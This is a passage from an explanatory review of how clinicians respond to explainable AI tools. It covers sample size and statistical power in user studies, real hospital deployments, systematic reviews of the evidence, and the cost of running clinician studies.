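With ten clinicians, increasing the number of cases each one judges from eight to 65 greatly reduces the standard error, but increasing it to 650 hardly helps because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between clinicians. Even with unlimited cases, the standard error would be 1.26 days. Having forty clinicians instead of ten judge 65 cases each halves the standard error, and takes fewer than half as many judgments as having ten clinicians judge 650 each.

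Baker and colleagues found the same levelling off in real data from a gambling task. Increasing the choices per person from 5 to 40 let them cut the sample from 400 people to 200 without losing power. With 200 people, going from 40 choices to 100 added little. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* likewise concludes that adding people increases power more than adding trials does.

#### When some cases suit the explanation better

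The formula doesn't account for how the effect of an explanation may vary between cases. A heatmap might help every clinician when the image is clear and mislead every clinician when it is blurred. This variation adds a term to the variance that shrinks only when researchers add cases.

Suppose the effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 8 days. The extra term is then 64 ÷ C. With 65 images, the standard error for 40 clinicians rises from 0.71 to 1.22 days, and adding more clinicians could never bring it below 0.99. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that, in general, when all participants respond to the same stimuli, power approaches a maximum as researchers add participants, and that maximum may be low if the stimuli are poor.

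Vignette experiments are particularly prone to this problem because they tend to have many clinicians and few cases. Gaube and colleagues recruited 223 doctors but used only eight X-rays. The study's arrows may have been especially helpful on those eight, and recruiting more doctors would not show whether they were.

Ignoring variation between stimuli can make results look more certain than they are. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed several brain-scanning datasets and found that the usual method inflated most test statistics by 50% to 200%. Their simulations showed that the problem gets worse with more participants and better with more stimuli. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows similar biases and recommends mixed models, which estimate the variation between people and between stimuli together.

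Another mistake is to treat every judgment as coming from a new person. Nicolson and colleagues probably did this when they tested confidence, the one measure that rose significantly when the sonographers saw explanations. They report a p-value far below 0.001 for the earlier rise, when participants first saw the model's estimates. The test they used can't produce a value below about 0.002 from ten pairs of averages, so they must have compared individual ratings. But 65 ratings from one sonographer are less informative than one rating each from 65 sonographers, so the evidence that explanations raised confidence is weaker than it looks.

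### A precise answer about the wrong clinicians

Standard errors measure precision, or how much the result would change if researchers drew another sample in the same way, but not whether the sample resembles the clinicians who will use the tool. A study of 400 radiologists at one hospital could be very precise, yet its result could be wrong for radiologists elsewhere, who may have different scanners, training and patients.

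Clinicians who volunteer for a study may not represent the profession. In an invented example, explanations reduce the error in clinicians' estimates by three days for those who are comfortable with AI and increase it by one day for everyone else. If 80% of volunteers are comfortable with AI, a study of volunteers will find an average improvement of 2.2 days. If 30% of the profession is comfortable with it, the true average is 0.2 days. Recruiting more volunteers with the same mix would make the 2.2-day estimate more precise but no closer to the true average.

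The ten participants in the ultrasound study came from four regions of the UK, so the results do not depend on one hospital. But seven worked in London and the South East, and nine were sonographers. Nicolson and colleagues warn that radiologists or emergency doctors might respond differently.

Cases can be unrepresentative too, sometimes deliberately. The ultrasound images covered the weeks of pregnancy about evenly, although routine scans cluster at certain stages. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, used 250 mammograms with cancer and 250 without. In screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so radiologists would have needed to read tens of thousands of ordinary mammograms to see as many cancers. The balanced set saves work, but radiologists who know that cancer is common in the test may read the images differently.

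Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, checked whether researchers take these limits into account. They examined 220 user studies from many fields, published between 2012 and mid-2022. In 88% of the studies, the researchers gave no reason for their sample size, and in 68% they drew conclusions about people or users in general. Among the quantitative studies, Peters and Carman found no clear evidence that those with broader conclusions had larger samples.

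Writing "participants preferred" instead of "people prefer" makes a paper about a small study more honest, but a hospital still has to decide whether its own staff resemble the participants. Researchers can help by recruiting from several hospitals and by describing who declined to take part.

### Rules of thumb from other fields

Researchers sometimes justify small samples with rules that were designed for other purposes. The best known comes from usability testing, in which people try out a product while researchers look for faults in its design. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, gives this formula:

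**share of problems found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ**

A test with n users should reveal a share 1 − (1 − L)^n of the usability problems, where L is the share that one user reveals, typically 31%. Five users should therefore reveal about 85%. Nielsen prefers three tests with five users each to one test with 15, because designers can fix problems between tests.

Even for finding faults, five users can be too few. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) describes a test with 60 users, from whom the researcher drew random groups. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a confusing display misleads one clinician in ten, five users have a 41% chance of revealing it by Nielsen's formula, and ten have a 65% chance.

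The rule works for common faults because a single observation can reveal one. If a sonographer can't find the button that shows the model's estimate, the designers know they have a problem. But one sonographer's error falling by seven days doesn't show that explanations reduce errors, because another's may rise by four. Estimating an effect requires averaging over such differences, and five people are rarely enough for that. Nielsen limits the rule to users who behave in similar ways, and on the same web page he recommends 20 users for quantitative studies.

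*How To Specify the Participant Group Size for Usability Studies* suggests 8 to 25 participants for comparisons where researchers want statistically significant findings, with 10 to 12 as a sensible starting point. The ultrasound study meets that standard, yet it had only about a 15% chance of detecting the effect it observed. With 25 participants, it could have reliably detected an effect of about 2.5 days. No fixed number is right for every comparison, because the number needed depends on the size of the effect and how much people vary.

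Interview researchers often stop when they reach saturation, the point at which new interviews add little new information. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one analysis that reached this point by the twelfth interview and another that reached it at the seventeenth. Research across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40 interviews. Twelve interviews may well reveal all the main complaints about a heatmap, but they can't show how common each complaint is. If three of the 12 clinicians say the heatmap marks the wrong area, the share of all clinicians who would agree could be from about 5% to 57%.

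For imaging research, Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers and cases. The Singapore study cites this advice in support of its 17 readers, four of whom were consultants. Four is the minimum for a believable sample of readers, but it does not guarantee enough statistical power, so researchers still have to calculate how many readers and cases they need to detect the difference that matters to them.

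### What small studies do well

Small studies can detect large effects. Ten participants were enough to show that the model's estimate reduced errors, because the reduction was large, at 7.8 days. Ten would also have been enough to detect an explanation that made almost everyone much less accurate, which is useful to know before paying for a larger study.

Small studies are good for finding out what can go wrong. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, the explanations put one sonographer off looking at the model's estimates. One case can't show how often this would happen, but it shows that it can, so the designers of the next study can look for it. The sonographers' complaints about the explanations are useful for the same reason.

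A small study can also help researchers plan a larger one. They can check that the instructions make sense, that the cases are neither too easy nor too hard, and that the software records what it should. They also get a first estimate of how much clinicians vary, though they need to allow for its uncertainty.

Small studies can also be combined. Eight similar studies with ten clinicians each would provide about as much information about a 1.36-day effect as one study with 80. If each team used its own images and recruited in a different place, the combined result would also cover a wider range of cases and clinicians. This works only if the teams publish all their results, significant or not. Otherwise, as Jaksic and colleagues warn, the combined estimate would be more precise but still exaggerated.

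## Clinicians using explanations at work

In March 2020, emergency doctors at two San Diego hospitals began seeing an AI heatmap next to most of their patients' chest X-rays. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) asked the doctors what they did with the heatmaps. Such evidence is rare. Only four of the 51 studies reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* took place in clinical practice or close to it.

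### Heatmaps in the emergency department

The San Diego model coloured each X-ray by the probability of pneumonia at each point. The heatmap took about four minutes to produce and appeared in the software the doctors already used. For a month from 8 April, research assistants contacted doctors remotely during their shifts and asked whether the heatmap was easy to use and whether and how it had contributed to a decision. They collected answers from 45 doctors about 202 X-rays, roughly 11% of those the model analysed.

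Doctors said the heatmap had contributed to their decisions for 41 of the 202 X-rays. They could name more than one kind of decision:

| What the heatmap contributed to | X-rays (out of 41) |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Which tests to order | 11 |
| How long the patient stayed in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |
| Something else | 9 |

In this deployment, doctors said the heatmap had affected the final diagnosis for only 3% of the X-rays. Carlile and colleagues did not measure diagnoses, so their study can't show whether the diagnoses changed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* nevertheless cites the deployment as real-world evidence that doctors did not change their diagnoses when they saw AI predictions with heatmaps.

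The study also can't show what effect explanations have. The heatmap was the model's prediction, not an explanation added to it, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without it.

Even so, several doctors said that the heatmap had led them to order a COVID-19 test, and some of those tests came back positive. Most experiments would miss this benefit. For example, an experiment that scored only the diagnosis from the X-ray would not count it. But these are the doctors' own accounts, given mid-shift, and answering was voluntary.

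Researchers still don't know whether such displays improve emergency decisions. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial AI system with one emergency physician on the X-rays of 920 patients. Combining both sets of findings caught more abnormalities but produced more false alarms. The physician had not seen the AI's results, and Damar and Yaman call for studies of what happens when doctors do.

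### Ultrasound feedback in six hospitals

Another of the four studies concerns fetal growth scans, which are useful only if the operator captures the right view of the head, abdomen and thigh bone. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a model that assesses whether an image is good enough to measure. The model outlines the anatomy, scores properties such as symmetry and magnification, and uses those scores to classify the image. The outlines and scores are part of the calculation and also serve as its explanation. Unlike a heatmap, they show the operator what to fix.

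Forty-six clinicians from six Danish hospitals looked at 12 still images with the model's feedback. They rated the model's scores as useful in 75% of cases and its outlines in 72%. The most expert group found the scores useful in 80% of cases, compared with 67% for trainees, who might seem to need the feedback most. Clinicians also tended to find the feedback less useful when the image was poor, even though operators most need to know what is wrong in those cases.

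The study used new scans from real pregnancies, recorded on video at two of the hospitals, but the model analysed the recordings afterwards, so nobody adjusted a probe in response to its feedback. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model improves scans or patient outcomes.

According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a third study, on narrowed arteries in the neck, found that diagnosis improved significantly across three centres. The review does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's grading.

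### Negotiating with advice

Interviews and think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, can show how clinicians arrive at a decision. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) took this approach with 24 intensive care clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They retrained the AI Clinician, the program from the sepsis experiment, on newer records and asked each participant to treat four patients. Participants saw the first patient without AI advice, the second with a recommendation, and the third with a recommendation and a chart of the measurements behind it. For the fourth, a chart compared five possible treatments and showed how often other clinicians had chosen each one.

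Participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw the recommendation alone. But they chose the same combination of fluids and vasopressors as the AI about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation.

The recordings revealed four ways of dealing with the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
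|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision themselves |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed, rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely or not at all, depending on how sure they were |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

Negotiation was the most common pattern, and a simple count of agreement measures it poorly. One doctor didn't really object to a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another was happy to let the AI set the amount of fluid once they agreed that the patient needed some. The first doctor would count as disagreeing with the AI and the second as agreeing, although both had accepted part of its advice.

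The advice sometimes affected doctors even when they didn't follow it. One doctor who kept to the original plan said the recommendation had made them think more about vasopressors than usual. Participants also rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of five treatments than when they had no AI. An explanation can therefore make a decision take more effort without changing it.

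The recordings also suggest why explanations had such a small average effect. One clinician chose to give fluids instead of restarting vasopressors because of the chart of five treatments. Another rejected a recommendation because the chart of measurements showed a low level of urea in the blood as a reason to give fluids, which made no sense to the clinician. As with the sonographers, such opposite reactions can cancel out in the average, though the study is too small to show how often this happens.

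Nearly half of the participants said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. One would have settled a disagreement with the AI by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and by doing an ultrasound. On a ward, a doctor puzzled by a recommendation might examine the patient, and the benefit would come from what the examination showed. Neither this study nor the sepsis experiment let doctors examine a patient.

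Some objections were to the program's fluid doses rather than its explanations. The doses were often far below what clinicians normally give, and one clinician compared 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

These clinicians were not at work either. They took part over Zoom, using past patients' records, and always saw the versions in the same order. Sivaraman and colleagues also chose moments when the program's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done, which probably produced more resistance than a typical shift would. Thinking aloud may also make people pay more attention to explanations, as it seemed to in the meal experiment. The results of a 2024 eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues are less encouraging about how carefully doctors check. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that doctors paid no more attention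 to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

### Checking the model against one's own judgment

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a prototype. The psychologists normally read patients' questionnaires to decide who should go on to an interview. The prototype used the same questionnaires to recommend treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It showed how probable each option was, how uncertain that estimate was, and which answers counted for and against the option.

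The psychologists made their own assessment first and then compared it with the model's. This was most useful with an invented patient who was afraid of bridges and heights. The psychologists found the case difficult because the patient's questionnaire totals were all low. The explanation highlighted a single answer, which they could check for themselves, where the patient reported having a phobia. Several of them realised that they had overlooked it. An accuracy score might reflect the improvement, but it wouldn't show how the improvement came about.

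In the interviews, one psychologist reported trusting the model more after using it "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me". The psychologists had no figures on the model's accuracy, so they had little besides agreement to judge it by. This is risky because a model that shares a clinician's blind spots will agree with that clinician most of the time, including when both are wrong.

The psychologists would let the model send clear cases to an interview, but not make a diagnosis or turn anyone away. A trust questionnaire could easily miss these limits. The psychologists also wanted the model to consider suicide risk and what patients wrote in their own words, which the prototype ignored. A better explanation of the patients' questionnaire scores would not have met either demand.

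The five participants made up more than half of the clinic's screening team. But four of them already used generative AI outside work, and more sceptical colleagues might have read the same charts differently.

### A trial with 106,000 women

AI assistance can be tested in everyday care on a very large scale. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

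The trial compared screening with AI to screening without it, so its results can't isolate the effect of explanations. Testing that effect would be simple in principle, since the software could show explanations for a random half of the women screened with AI.

Even this trial would have been too small to detect a modest effect of explanations on the share of cancers found. If seven in every 1,000 women have cancer, the AI half of the trial would include about 370 cancers, 185 with explanations and 185 without. Researchers would then have 80% power only if explanations changed the detection rate by about 12 percentage points, almost twice the difference that the AI itself made. They would learn more from events that happen every day, such as radiologists overruling the AI, if they could later establish who had been right.

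### What months of use could change

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found no study that followed clinicians over time. Researchers therefore don't know whether clinicians get better at judging when to follow a model, whether they tire of its explanations, or whether relying on it erodes their own skills.

Trust can shift within a single session. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), 20 Dutch radiologists looked for lung nodules on seven CT scans. Half saw only the AI's findings, and the other half also saw features of each nodule, such as its size and margin. Trust fell significantly in the group with explanations, perhaps because the listed features did not always seem to justify the AI's estimate of cancer risk. The two groups changed their assessments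 about equally often. With only ten radiologists in each group, the study is weak evidence that explanations reduce trust. The Danish psychologists became more trusting within an hour, so trust can also rise during early use. Neither study shows how much clinicians would trust the AI after using it for longer.

Long use also exposes clinicians to rare errors. Suppose a sonographer uses a model on 20 scans a day, and text printed in the corner of the image causes an error on one scan in 500. The sonographer would see this error about once every five weeks, whereas a reader study with 65 images would have only a 12% chance of including it. If the heatmap highlighted the corner each time, the sonographer might eventually become suspicious. But by then the sonographer would have seen hundreds of unremarkable heatmaps and might no longer be looking at them.

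Clinicians can learn from a model's errors only if they find out about them. An emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went home, and a missed breast cancer may not be found until long after the screening. For sepsis, nobody knows even afterwards what dose would have been correct. Without this feedback, months of experience might make clinicians more comfortable with a model but no better at spotting its mistakes.

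Long studies are difficult because researchers, like clinicians, must wait for the correct answers. They also need a tool that a hospital actually uses, and many of the explanations in these studies existed only in prototypes. Over several months, developers may update the model, staff may leave, and colleagues may tell each other about its faults, all of which makes it harder to compare those who see explanations with those who don't. Researchers are also limited in what they can ask of a busy department. Carlile and colleagues kept their survey to three questions to avoid interrupting patient care.

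Software could collect some of the evidence without interrupting anyone. It could record whether clinicians open an explanation and whether they then change a decision. It could also hide explanations for a random selection of patients in the first month and again in the sixth. If hiding them made a difference in the first month but not the sixth, clinicians had either stopped using the explanations or learned enough from them to no longer need them. Researchers could tell which by checking whether clinicians had become better at rejecting the model's errors without explanations.

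## Reviews of how the published studies were done

Most researchers who propose a way to explain a model never test it on anyone. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how rare such tests are. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers and preprints about explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read these 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

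The true share is almost certainly higher, because they counted all the other papers as untested without reading them. They searched for "human" or "user" just before one of a short list of words, such as "test", "trial" or "interview". The list left out "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Other researchers have found many more than 128 such papers. Peters and Carman had 220 by mid-2022, and Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607.

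Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a survey of leading conferences, found a higher share, with about a fifth of 300 papers testing explanations with users. The share depends partly on which papers should count toward the total. For example, scientists who use explanations to find patterns in their own data may not need a user study.

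Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Some researchers only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the output was explainable, and others compared their explanation with one that contained grammatical errors.

Healthcare researchers often skip user testing too. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues checked 274 papers on healthcare applications and rejected 84 because they had no user study and another 39 because they did not evaluate the explanation. These papers came from a search for words such as "user" and "evaluation", so untested explanations are probably more common in healthcare research as a whole. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, covers 20 studies of AI for scans done at the bedside or in a clinic. Fifteen never mentioned explainability, and only two showed explanations to clinical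 users. None tested whether users understood the explanations or changed a decision because of them.

### The size of healthcare studies

Four reviews describe the studies that do involve clinicians. Earlier sections cited one of them, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), for individual studies. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers designed and reported their tests. The other two are by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues and by Rosenbacke and colleagues.

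| Review | Studies | Coverage | Participants per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Din and colleagues | 51 | Medical images, to November 2025 | Median 10; ten or fewer in 65% of studies |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 | All health data, to May 2024 | Mean 34.5; 16 or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies |
| Babakov and colleagues | 42 | All medical data, 2018–2023 | Ten or fewer in most studies |
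| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | Clinicians' trust, to March 2023 | 2 to 295 |

The mean of 34.5 participants is much higher than the median of 10, partly because of a few large studies. One study in the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had 262 participants. Quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants can reliably detect only large effects, but just six of the 21 studies this small listed sample size as a limitation.

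The figures from Din and colleagues are slightly wrong because the largest group they counted as clinicians was 118 people in the *GANterfactual* study who had no medical training. Without them, the mean falls from 16.9 to 14.9.

The review also left out some of the largest experiments, including the chest X-ray experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (457 clinicians) and both melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues (116 and 76 clinicians). This may be because Din and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned surveys or questionnaires, which would favour studies that collected ratings over those that measured accuracy.

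The reviews' selection rules also exclude other large experiments. Din and colleagues excluded explanations that people had made by hand, which ruled out the mammogram experiment with 92 radiologists. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded simulated AI, which would rule out the antidepressant experiment with 220 clinicians. These rules make sense for reviews of working tools, but they remove experiments in which researchers controlled what clinicians saw. The typical study is small, but these reviews understate the quality of the best evidence.

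### What "high risk of bias" means here

Din and colleagues rate 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and eight at low risk. These ratings add up to 52, but the review covers 51 studies, so they may have counted one twice.

The ratings depend heavily on sample size. Any study with fewer than 10 clinicians counts as high risk, however well designed, and a study with 10 to 19 is rated moderate risk at best. Din and colleagues took these thresholds from research on questionnaires and interviews, and admit that they are somewhat arbitrary.

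This rule confuses imprecision with bias. A careful experiment with eight radiologists may give a very uncertain answer without skewing it in a particular direction. A large study can also get a good rating without measuring the effect of explanations. The eight low-risk studies include the San Diego deployment, which had no comparison group, and a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations help should therefore not rely on these ratings to choose which studies to believe.

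### Missing details and missing comparisons

Babakov and colleagues found that most papers showed what the explanation looked like but left out much of what participants did. In 29 of the 42 papers, it was unclear whether the study took place online or in person, and 38 didn't discuss payment. Such gaps make a study hard to repeat. In one of the other four papers, participants became co-authors, which gave them a reason to want a good result.

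None of the 42 studies had a plan published before data collection (preregistration), so readers can't check whether the researchers chose their main outcome after seeing the results. The researchers did no statistical tests in 29 papers, and in 24 they used proxy tasks instead of asking clinicians to make decisions about patients.

The most serious gap is the lack of suitable comparisons. Sixteen papers evaluated an explainable AI without comparing it with anything. About a dozen compared clinicians working alone with clinicians using an explainable AI. Only two compared the same AI with and without explanations, which isolates the effect of the explanations.

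The problem extends beyond medicine. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed lack features such as a baseline, a placebo explanation or a discussion of limitations. Shymanski and colleagues also want researchers to compare explanations with a better baseline than no explanation. A placebo explanation could be that baseline, and the antidepressant experiment is a rare healthcare study that included one.

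Researchers also tend to leave out facts about participants that could affect the results. Most of the healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed did not report what participants knew about AI.

### Conclusions broader than the samples

Most of the 220 user studies that Peters and Carman examined gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 did not report a power analysis, the calculation of how many participants are needed. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies justified their sample sizes, although interviewers can do so, for example by reporting that they reached saturation, the point at which new interviews stop adding new information.

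Most of the papers also drew conclusions about people or users in general. A single broad sentence was enough for a paper to count, so this result partly reflects writing style.

Peters and Carman tested whether researchers who draw broader conclusions have larger samples to support them. Among the quantitative papers, they found no statistically significant relationship (p = 0.061), but the relationship became significant when they excluded preprints (p = 0.027). The correlation rose only from 0.17 to 0.21, so both results are best read as evidence that broader conclusions go with slightly larger samples.

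Only 23 of the 220 papers were aimed at experts in a field such as medicine or law, so these findings mainly describe studies of lay people and technical specialists. Among the studies of lay people, 70% gave no sign that the researchers had checked whether participants had a background in computing or AI, which can change how people respond to explanations.

### Mostly positive results, except on safety

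Din and colleagues sorted the results of the imaging studies by what researchers had measured. The table includes only studies that measured an outcome directly. "Safety" means whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
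| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations appear to help with everything except the problem many people hope they will solve, but six studies are too few to establish this. If two of six are positive, the true share among similar studies could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

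The six studies were also small, with six to 28 clinicians each. Both studies with positive results tested tools designed to make clinicians think harder. One tool gave arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Federico Cabitza led both studies, so other teams still need to confirm the results.

The two negative results come from *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* and the breast cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues. In the first, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had got wrong. This shows that explanations don't reliably prevent over-reliance, but a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that explanations caused the over-reliance. In the breast cancer study, accuracy fell as the displays became more detailed.

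The chest X-ray experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is a better test of safety than any of the six studies, because it had far more clinicians and included deliberately biased models. Heatmaps did not prevent most of the harm from wrong advice. The evidence that explanations often fail to protect clinicians from errors is therefore stronger than it appears from the table.

### Why so many results are positive

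Self-reported understanding is easier to improve than some other outcomes, because an explanation gives clinicians something to read or look at, and many will say that it helped. Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's outputs. In another study, which Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, about 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Their answers are weaker evidence than a comparison of trust with and without explanations.

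The 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed measured trust (29 studies) and usefulness (27) more often than performance (23) and reliance (two). One study measured whether the explanation correctly described the model's reasoning.

How reviewers classify results adds to the problem. Din and colleagues count an increase in trust as positive, whether or not the trust was warranted. They also count a study as positive on preference if clinicians clearly preferred one explanation to another, which does not show that either explanation helped.

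The choice of outcome can't be the whole reason, because decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies, almost the same share as for trust. Missing comparisons are a more likely reason here. Din and colleagues list the neurosurgeon study by Jin and colleagues as an example of a positive effect although, as they note elsewhere in the review, nearly all of its six-point rise in accuracy came from the AI's prediction and not from the heatmap. If they classified other studies in the same way, many of the 23 positive results may show only that AI helps clinicians.

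Of the 34 studies, 23 reported positive results, which is suspiciously many. A study like the ultrasound experiment, with ten participants, had about a 15% chance of detecting an explanation effect of the size it observed. If that were typical, only about five of the 34 studies would have found a significant improvement. The power of the other studies is unknown, and some researchers probably called a result positive without testing whether it was statistically significant. Still, so many positive results are hard to explain given small samples and small effects, unless most of the studies measured something larger than the explanation effect or researchers reported their results selectively.

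Selective publication is plausible but hard to prove. Of the 42 papers that Babakov and colleagues reviewed, 21 reported a positive effect, 14 a mixed one, and one an effect that wasn't positive, while the other six were unclear. When researchers compared their own new method with existing ones, they reported a positive effect in seven of nine papers. They had an interest in the result and chose the competing methods, but the new methods may also have been better, and nine papers are too few to tell.

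Babakov and colleagues attribute overly optimistic conclusions to a lack of statistical tests, but their figures only weakly support this. Effects were positive in 15 of 28 papers without statistical tests and in six of 13 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A standard check for selective publication is whether small studies find larger effects than big ones, since small studies with disappointing results are the easiest to leave unpublished. Reviewers can do this only if studies report their effects in comparable ways. Preregistration would also help, because it leaves a public record of studies that researchers started but never published.

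### What a count of positive studies can't show

Counting studies gives a study with six clinicians the same weight as one with a hundred, and an improvement of one percentage point the same weight as one of ten. It can also make two similar results look contradictory.

In the first melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, adding explanations raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval −1.0 to 2.8), which was not significant. In the follow-up, it raised accuracy by 2.8 points (0.6 to 5.0), which was significant. These intervals, based on the published figures, overlap so much that the true effect could be the same in both studies, even though a count of significant results would record one study with no effect and one with a positive effect.

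A meta-analysis averages the sizes of the effects, giving more weight to more precise studies, instead of counting how many studies found a benefit. For these two results, the standard method gives an average gain of about 1.7 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.1. This is more informative than "one out of two", but it doesn't correct for flaws that the studies share, such as always showing the explanations last.

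A count is also a poor way to compare types of explanation. Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or clinical concepts look more promising than heatmaps. However, their strongest evidence for examples is the *GANterfactual* study, whose participants had no medical training. In the largest study of clinical concepts they reviewed, on fetal growth scans, 46 clinicians rated the model's feedback without a comparison. Several of the disappointing heatmap results come from experiments that measured accuracy with the AI's output alone and again with the heatmap added, so heatmaps may look worse partly because researchers have tested them more strictly. Din and colleagues also warn that few studies have compared types directly.

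Differences between studies also make it hard to tell who benefits. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found four studies that related clinicians' experience to their performance, with conflicting results. In one, senior doctors outperformed junior ones, while in another there was no significant difference. In a third, the most experienced participants gained more from the AI when it came with explanations, and the least experienced had the largest decline. The studies used different tasks and tools, so all of these results could be correct.

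### Attempts to pool the results

Din and colleagues judged that the imaging studies differed too much in their images, specialties, explanations and outcomes for a meta-analysis to be feasible. However, researchers have pooled results on related questions.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies from many fields and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Such a correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The narrow interval applies only to the average, so individual studies may find correlations outside it. It is more than twice as wide as an interval calculated by assuming the same correlation everywhere, which suggests that the true correlation varies between settings.

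A correlation also can't establish that explanations increase trust, since people who already trust a system may find it easier to understand. Atf and Lewis had to leave out studies that didn't report the necessary statistics. If researchers are less likely to report full statistics for disappointing results, the average will be too high.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that the user studies Rong and colleagues surveyed often gave inconsistent results for trust, understanding, usability and performance. Even a reliable effect on trust would not show whether people make better decisions.

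*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* shows that researchers can pool clinicians' decisions when the studies share a task. It combined 67,700 evaluations of possible skin cancers from 12 studies and found that AI assistance improved diagnosis at every level of training, with the largest improvement among clinicians who weren't dermatologists. However, it compared clinicians with and without AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. A similar analysis of explanations would need several studies of the same task that all report clinicians' accuracy with the AI's output alone and with the explanation added.

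## What a clinician study costs and why few are repeated

Researchers often blame cost for the small samples and missing comparisons in studies with clinicians. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, for example, argue that recruiting clinicians and simulating their workplace takes a lot of time and money, and that repeating a study at other institutions can be prohibitively expensive. They give no figures, but the times other researchers published allow a rough estimate, which suggests that clinicians' fees are often not the main obstacle.

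### Where the time and money go

Researchers first have to build an interface, prepare cases with known answers and get ethics approval. They then recruit and pay participants, run the sessions, deal with dropouts and analyse the results. The table shows what Nagendran and colleagues report about these steps for the sepsis experiment, and Nicolson and colleagues for the ultrasound study.

| | Sepsis experiment | Ultrasound study |
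|---|---|---|
| Participants | 86 | 10 |
| Interface | Web page designed to resemble British hospital records | Existing software for annotating images |
| Cases | 24 patients from an American database | 65 images from an existing research dataset |
| Ethics approval | One British university, plus two American institutions for the patient data | One British university |
| Sessions | One of about 45 minutes | Three, at least a day apart |
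| Dropouts | None | None |
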